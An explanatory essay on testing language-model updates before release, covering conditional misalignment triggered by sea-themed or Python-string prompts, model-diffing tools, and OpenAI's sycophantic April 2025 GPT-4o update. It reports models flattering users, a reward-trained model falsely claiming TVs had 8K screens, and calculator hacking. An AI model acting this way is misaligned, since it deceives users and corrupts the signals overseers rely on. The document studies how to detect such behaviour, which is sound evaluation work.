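An evaluator who breaks a rate down by country or age may still miss a change that depends on a prompt's subject or format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions such as how to make money quickly. When the researchers reworded three of the questions to involve the sea, for example by asking how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, the model gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time.

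A second dataset combined ordinary chats with insecure code. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the figure was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the figures were below 2.1% without that prompt and 31.2% with it. As the share of insecure code rose, misalignment with the Python prompt rose on average but fell on some individual questions, which the average concealed.

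The researchers fine-tuned on deliberately bad examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how often RL creates such conditions. But the cue resembled the training data each time, which suggests where to look. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) makes a related argument about current models and presents two tools, SURF and TURF, that find unintended behaviors and trace them to training examples. In one case, a model disputed true claims after training on examples that rejected false ones. Adding examples that accepted true claims reduced the problem.

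A developer can use the same reasoning before a release. If a reward applies only under some condition, such as a personality, a tool or a product feature, the developer should measure results for that condition separately. OpenAI already had a list of personalities and a separate reward for at least one of them, so it could have compared old and new models within each personality before anyone noticed the goblins.

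Dividing the results by type of task is also useful. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Claude models in which code for databases and logins stayed stable across versions, while output for tasks that required structured data changed more. Overall correctness scores did not show this difference.

### A procedure for reading answers

Separate rates for each group still cover only the behaviors that somebody has decided to count. To find others, people have to read answers, and a few precautions make their reading much more reliable:

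1. List the settings that matter, such as each personality, tool and type of conversation, and draw the same number of real openings from each, for example 60.
2. Have the old and new models answer every opening with the same system prompt. Remove the models' names and show each pair of answers in random order.
3. Have at least two people read the pairs separately. They write down every difference they notice, however trivial, before they discuss it or learn which model wrote which answer.
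4. Turn each recurring difference into a rule that somebody else could apply, and count how often each model's answers satisfy it.
5. Repeat the count on fresh openings that nobody used to find the difference.
6. Report the result for each setting, then weight the settings by their share of traffic to estimate the overall rate.

Drawing equally from each setting matters because a random sample of 600 ChatGPT responses would have contained only about 15 Nerdy ones. Sixty pairs from a setting give a reader about a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in one out of 20 answers there.

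Suppose a reader notes that one of the two answers often tells an upset user to trust their instincts. The rule "the answer urges the user to act on a feeling without mentioning any risk" would be easier to count than the note "too encouraging." Suppose exactly one answer satisfies this rule in 40 of the fresh pairs, and the new model wrote that answer in 30 of them. The difference is probably real, because if both models were equally likely to satisfy the rule, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about two of every thousand tests.

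The fresh openings are essential because readers pick out the differences that look most striking in the first batch, and some of those will be due to chance. Counting them in the same answers would make these chance differences look real.

The procedure doesn't determine whether a difference is bad. An evaluator has to judge that, and may decide that more tables are harmless but more encouragement for upset users is harmful. Recording even trivial differences helps, because they can reveal a reward that nobody knew was affecting the model.

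### Automated comparison of models

Language models can now do much of this reading. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates a similar sequence. The software groups prompts by subject and has both versions of a model answer them. A language model then reads about 20 pairs of answers from each group and describes one difference. Another model receives that description and new answers, one at a time, and rates which version each answer resembles without being told which version wrote it. The software keeps the description only if the ratings separate the two versions better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

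To check the method, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran this test four times for each persona. In every run, the software found the persona using groups of prompts written for other personas, and on average 65% of those groups revealed it. The test is easy because an instruction to adopt a persona affects most answers.

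Results varied more when the model had really changed. When Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, the software confirmed 108 of 135 descriptions on average. For a model with a narrow edit to its factual knowledge, it confirmed 41. The number of confirmed differences roughly tracked the extent of the change.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) report the closest published case to a release evaluation in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a newer preview on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. One of their methods uses a language model to describe the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar descriptions. The other feeds the answers to a separate model, breaks that model's internal activity into recognizable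 features with a sparse autoencoder, and finds the features that differ most between the two sets of answers.

Both methods showed that the preview used more tables, a change that Google had not documented, and nobody had to suggest looking for tables. The researchers confirmed the change by counting the answers with a table, whose share had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Mathematical notation had also become more common, rising from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language model described the change in tables in general terms, while the autoencoder described it in terms of the characters that draw a table, so the autoencoder might be particularly good at finding tics such as "goblin".

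In the same study, both methods detected a concentrated change, which was harmful advice from a Qwen model that the researchers had trained on risky financial advice. One description of this change applied to only 3.4% of the new pairs but matched the correct model in every one of those. However, neither method discovered that a version of Gemma 2 had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the prompts gave this assumption a chance to show, and it rarely showed even on those. Kempf and colleagues found only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

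Comparing the models' internal activity might reveal such a hidden assumption. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a method that sorts internal features into those that two models share and those that only one has. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether it controls a behavior. In all five attempts, the method found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for views in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre.

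Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. Nobody has tested this, and when the post appeared in March 2026, the researchers had not applied the method to any frontier model. Each comparison can also produce thousands of features, and only a few may matter, so people still have to sort through them.

### False alarms, few readers and rare behavior

Automated tools can report patterns that don't exist. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with several methods that use a language model to find patterns in another model's behavior. On average, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The study looked for patterns in a single model, so the rates could be higher or lower when comparing two versions for a release.

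The remedy resembles the fresh openings in the manual procedure. Madras and colleagues spent half of their queries on finding candidate patterns and half on testing them. They converted the p-value from each test into a score:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator fixes in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 gives a score of 50. The evaluator has K candidates and chooses α, the average share of findings that may be false. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k highest-scoring candidates all score at least K/(αk), and keeps those k candidates. With 20 candidates and α = 10%, a single finding must score at least 200, but five findings must each score at least 40.

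This brought the share of false findings down to about the 10% target. It also cut the number of true findings by 36% on average, because it left fewer queries for the search and required stronger evidence. The researchers' own method, DISCO, doesn't require fixing the number of candidates in advance, and it found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee. A moderate number of false alarms may be acceptable in a release evaluation, since a person can check 20 candidates in an afternoon but never sees the patterns that the software discarded.

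Human review has false alarms too, especially when evaluators split the results finely. Checking 20 behaviors in each of 50 groups takes 1,000 comparisons, so an evaluator should expect about 50 false alarms at the 5% significance level. Evaluators can reduce the number by naming the most important groups beforehand and treating apparent shifts in other groups as candidates for a second test.

At two minutes per pair, one reader needs 20 hours to read 600 pairs. A developer can do that for a release candidate but probably not for every version it trains. It therefore makes sense to run automated comparisons often and save human readers for release candidates and the differences the software finds.

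The first reading can fairly be criticized as subjective, since one person may notice a tone that another misses. That criticism applies less to the counts. Zhang and colleagues asked two people who did not know the hypothesis to label 150 replies as clearing the poster, challenging the poster or neither. The two agreed on 88% of the replies, compared with about a third expected by chance. A count also carries more weight in a launch decision than an impression does. Managers can easily overrule an impression, as OpenAI did with its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

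Rare behavior is harder to catch. Someone reading 600 ordinary answers from GPT-5.4 would have had about a 19% chance of seeing any calculator hacking, and might have dismissed a single case as an oddity. Sampling equally from each setting raises that chance only if the behavior is much more common in one of the listed settings.

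## Trying the update on users and deciding whether to launch

Before OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the new model scored well on offline tests and users liked it in an A/B test, but a few expert testers thought something was off. OpenAI trusted the scores and the users, and the testers turned out to be right. The case raises the questions of whether the A/B test could have revealed the fault at all and how much weight evaluators should give a tester's unease when every metric looks good.

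### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since the model's launch. It often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single model for each update. The April update combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, with changes to memory and data freshness, among others. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

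Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI chose the version of the update it released. They and their colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

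The offline tests of behavior also generally looked good, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. That left the expert testers to catch it, and accounts of what they said differ. OpenAI writes that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

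The newspaper's sources describe a more specific objection. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test result. In that case, OpenAI had a fairly precise warning but no procedure to turn it into evidence for the launch decision.

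OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call." The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away about unearned flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday, April 28, it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

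### Why users' approval could not settle the matter

OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update added the same kind of click to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn them in a trial too, whether by being more useful or by flattering people. This explanation is an inference from OpenAI's account. The company writes only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, and gives no figures for the trial.

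In simplified form, the trial measured a sum:

change in approval = effect of changed usefulness + effect of changed flattery

A rise of 2 percentage points doesn't show how much came from usefulness and how much from flattery. The model could have become more useful and no more flattering, adding 2 points, or it could have lost 3 points by becoming less useful and gained 5 by becoming much more flattering. Part of the rise was perhaps real, since the users in the trial may well have liked the fresher data and better memory.

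A larger trial of the same kind would have measured the same total more precisely. Suppose 80% of the old model's ratings are thumbs-up, and 82% of the new model's. With 1,000 ratings per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to 5.4 percentage points. With 100,000 ratings per model, it runs from about 1.7 to 2.3. The developer can then be confident that approval rose, but still doesn't know why.

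The trial may even have made things worse, because OpenAI used it to choose among several candidates. If two versions are equally useful and one flatters more, users will usually favor the flattering one. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a model wrote many answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. Picking the most popular of a handful of models favors flattery in the same way, though much more weakly than training does. OpenAI hasn't described how sycophantic the other candidates were, so we don't know whether this affected the choice of HH.

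Besides thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI considers return visits and side-by-side choices, which flattery probably improves too. The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that sided with either them or the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

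In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. They also trusted the model more, but they became more convinced that they were in the right (by 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones) and less willing to apologize or make amends (by 28% and 10%). A developer running an A/B test that tracked only ratings and intended return visits would therefore have chosen the model that gave worse advice.

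The live experiment probably exaggerates the preference for the sycophantic model. The researchers instructed that model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some people may have disliked the second model for being harsh. The experiment with imagined disputes was a fairer comparison because the researchers took real GPT-4o answers and had GPT-4o rewrite them to reach the forum's verdict in a similar style. The increases in ratings were just as large.

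*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of real conversations with Claude. It studied conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. In some, for example, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users, including emojis and instructions on when to send them. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than usual. The severe forms occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations in the main study, so an increase in them would hardly change the average rating, and the small change would probably look like an improvement.

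### What else the trial could have measured

An A/B test produces thousands of replies to real users, and the developer can examine what they say as well as count clicks. Suppose OpenAI had asked a grader to label the sycophantic replies in a random sample from each version. If the share had doubled from 2% to 4%, about 1,200 replies per version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change. A trial with a few thousand users would easily produce that many.

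The grader has to be independent of the reward, or it may favor the same bad behavior. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a grader that predicts which of two answers people would choose) whose developers had explicitly trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it still sometimes scored the answer that took more control away from the user higher. A general grader of answer quality therefore isn't enough, and before a trial an evaluator should check the grader on pairs of answers where people agree which one is sycophantic.

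Delayed ratings would help in a different way. A user who buys a television on a chatbot's advice may be delighted that evening and annoyed a week later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built this situation into a training experiment. A small Llama model advised simulated customers who couldn't see the products' features and had to ask about them. The researchers scored each purchase by whether it met the customer's requirement:

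- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer whose purchase didn't meet the requirement scored −1.
- A customer whose purchase did meet it scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

If a customer needed an 8K screen and paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800, the score was 0.8.

When training rewarded ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' actual results fell, eventually below zero. The model had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K screens when they didn't. When the simulated customers saw some information about how the purchase turned out before giving their ratings, satisfaction and results rose together. In a separate online study, people who used the model trained on these delayed ratings also made better purchases and were more satisfied.

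These were small models, and shopping is an easy case because the buyer soon finds out whether the product fits. People may never learn what would have happened if they had apologized to a friend. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that regret shows up in ratings. When users appeared to have acted on the model's moral judgments or sent messages it had written for them, thumbs-up rates were well below usual. Some of these users wrote that the message they sent "wasn't me." But someone who still believes a false story has no reason to regret the conversation, so delayed ratings would miss the most successful deceptions.

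A developer can avoid this weakness by measuring outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether code from the trial still passes its tests a week later or whether a user had to return with the same problem. These records rarely exist for personal advice, and collecting them would raise privacy concerns. An independent grader is therefore the most practical addition for detecting sycophancy. It is also the fastest, since waiting two weeks after a conversation to collect a rating delays the launch by at least two weeks.

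### How much a tester's doubt should count

The testers' impressions were the only evidence OpenAI had that didn't point toward launching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of updates cause a serious behavioral shift. Testers report that something feels off in 60% of those updates and 15% of the rest. The A/B test passes 90% of both groups.

| Out of 1,000 updates | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
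|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Testers raise a doubt | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| Testers raise a doubt and the A/B test passes | 54 | 121.5 | 31% |
| Testers raise no doubt | 40 | 765 | 5% |

The doubt triples the probability of a serious shift, from 10% to about 31%. The passing A/B result leaves it there, because a result that is equally likely for good and bad updates carries no information about which kind this one is. In odds form, the calculation is:

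odds after the doubt = (0.10/0.90) × (0.60/0.15) = 4/9

If good and bad updates each had a 90% chance of passing the A/B test, a pass would multiply these odds by 0.90/0.90 = 1, leaving them unchanged. If flattery helps a model pass, the factor is above 1. With pass rates of 95% for bad updates and 80% for good ones, a pass would raise the probability that the update is bad from 31% to about 35%. On these assumptions, OpenAI was wrong to treat the A/B result as a reason to discount the testers.

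A probability of 31% also means the update is more likely to be fine than not, so a sensible response is to run a targeted test before deciding. Suppose OpenAI had written a quick sycophancy test that catches 80% of bad updates, wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and makes its errors independently of the testers. If the testers had doubts about an update, failing this test would raise the probability of a serious shift from 31% to 78%, and passing it would lower the probability to 9%. If the update passed, the developer could try a small release and watch it closely.

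How much weight testers' doubts deserve depends on how well testers can tell good updates from bad ones. If they doubted 40% of good updates instead of 15%, their doubt would raise the probability that an update is bad only to 14%. A developer could learn the real rates by recording each tester's opinion before a launch and comparing it with what happened later. But with five updates a year, of which perhaps one in ten is bad, that would take decades. It would be much faster to mix in a few altered models, such as one with a hidden instruction to flatter, and see how often testers notice them without being warned.

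Testers who judge a model mainly by its tone may approve a sycophantic model that sounds dry and object to a friendly one that gives honest advice. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, informal answers with neutral, machine-like ones and found that the style did not significantly change how sycophancy affected people's judgments. The version of the study published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, in which sycophantic answers had similar effects whether participants thought they came from a person or an AI.

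### The case for and against blocking a launch on a feeling

If OpenAI had blocked every update that raised doubts, it would have blocked 195 of the 1,000 in the example, 135 of them good and 60 bad. Delaying a good update keeps a better model from users and may also hold back a fix for some other problem. Blocking on every doubt therefore makes sense only if launching a bad update does more than 135/60 = 2.25 times as much damage as delaying a good one. That condition seems easy to meet for a change that could reinforce delusions in some of 500 million weekly users, but it may not be for an annoying verbal habit.

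There are other reasons to be cautious about objections that nobody has to define. They are hard to answer, and a team could use them to stall a change it simply dislikes. Testers are also a small group with particular tastes. The April case is famous because the doubts were right. If testers had raised the same doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine, the public would probably never have heard, so one correct warning is weak evidence that such warnings are usually right.

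But the testers were looking for problems the numbers could miss, so overruling them because the numbers look good defeats the purpose of the sessions. The developer can hold the launch until somebody has written a rule for counting the behavior that worried the testers and used it to compare the old and new answers, which might take a few days. If the counts don't differ, the launch goes ahead. This limits the delay from a false alarm, and the people who want to launch have to explain why they should.

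Some would argue that none of this matters much if a developer can undo a bad release quickly, and the April episode partly supports them. OpenAI reduced the effect within about three days of starting the release and restored the older model two days later. A two-week hold on every doubtful update would have delayed far more good changes than bad ones.

However, fast rollback works only if someone notices the fault quickly. People noticed the flattery because it was blatant and they could joke about it online. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that at the time OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. They and their colleagues found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They don't attribute these cases to HH, which was in service for only a few days. But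 harm of this kind develops over weeks in private conversations, and a developer who waits for public complaints will learn of it late.

Rolling back also restores the previous version's faults. OpenAI returned to a version from late March that staff called GG, which the company described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

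Comparing each update only with the one before it can miss gradual drift. If the rate of sycophantic answers starts at 2% and each update raises it by a tenth of its current value, five updates raise it to about 3.2%, but each step is too small for most tests to detect. Developers can guard against this by also comparing every candidate with an older version kept as a fixed reference.

A staged release, in which the developer gives the model to a growing share of users, limits the damage while the developer gathers evidence. A bad model that reaches 1% of users for two weeks produces about as much exposure as a full release lasting three and a half hours. HH was in full release for roughly four days, nearly 30 times as much. But the A/B test was already a small release of this kind, and it didn't catch the fault. People in an ordinary A/B test usually don't know they have a new model and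 can't easily compare experiences, which may be why the complaints came only after the full launch. A longer first stage would have helped only if OpenAI had also looked at something other than approval.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its post of May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its A/B tests, offer some models to volunteers in an "alpha" phase before release, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

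Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provided evidence that the company had adopted sycophancy tests. On a fixed set of prompts that resembled real traffic, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The A/B tests in April had recorded whether people liked the model, but not how often it was sycophantic.

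During training, OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward to reduce it. If the same grader or a similar one produced these test results, the test again shared a signal with the reward, and the model may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader recognizes. OpenAI doesn't say how the two graders were related. The sample from real traffic makes it less likely that GPT-5 had only learned to handle the test prompts, but the grader could still miss some kinds of sycophancy. Ratings by people who had no part in the training would be a better check.

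Users' reactions to GPT-5 are further evidence against relying on approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend, although experts considered it safer. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An A/B test based on approval could therefore have counted against a real improvement, just as one had favored HH.

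It is harder to tell how much OpenAI changed its use of feedback. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that the company had changed it and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but gives no details. OpenAI still looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it considered a sign that ChatGPT was useful. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may also return because a model flatters them. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click a few seconds after an answer, but a model could still keep people satisfied by agreeing with them.

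OpenAI has also published more about updates between major releases. In October 2025, it released test results comparing the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behavior. Outsiders could at least see what had changed and on which tests, which they couldn't do for the April update.

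The clearest examples of staged release come from models that act as agents. Before employees could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, OpenAI required it to pass alignment tests, then kept it in restricted deployment for an initial period. Monitoring software alerted people who could stop a task, and OpenAI used what it learned to design the safeguards for the public release. Through limited internal use, OpenAI also found the unwanted actions that led it to pause the long-running model described earlier. But OpenAI introduced the controls on Astra because of its hacking abilities and the Hugging Face incident, and employees who use a model for coding are unlikely to notice if it gives bad marriage advice.

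Forecasts from deployment simulation make it possible to check some launch claims. OpenAI says it has used the results in deployment decisions, and it pre-registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, recording them before checking them against real use. A developer could do something similar with an A/B test, using it to predict the rate of sycophantic answers before a full launch and then publishing the rate it observes a month later.

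The promise to let doubts block a launch is the hardest for outsiders to verify, because a quietly postponed launch leaves no public trace. OpenAI could report each year how many updates its testers questioned, how many of those it held back, and how the rest behaved in use. That would show whether the promise has had any effect, and would begin to replace the invented 60% and 15% in the calculation with real figures.
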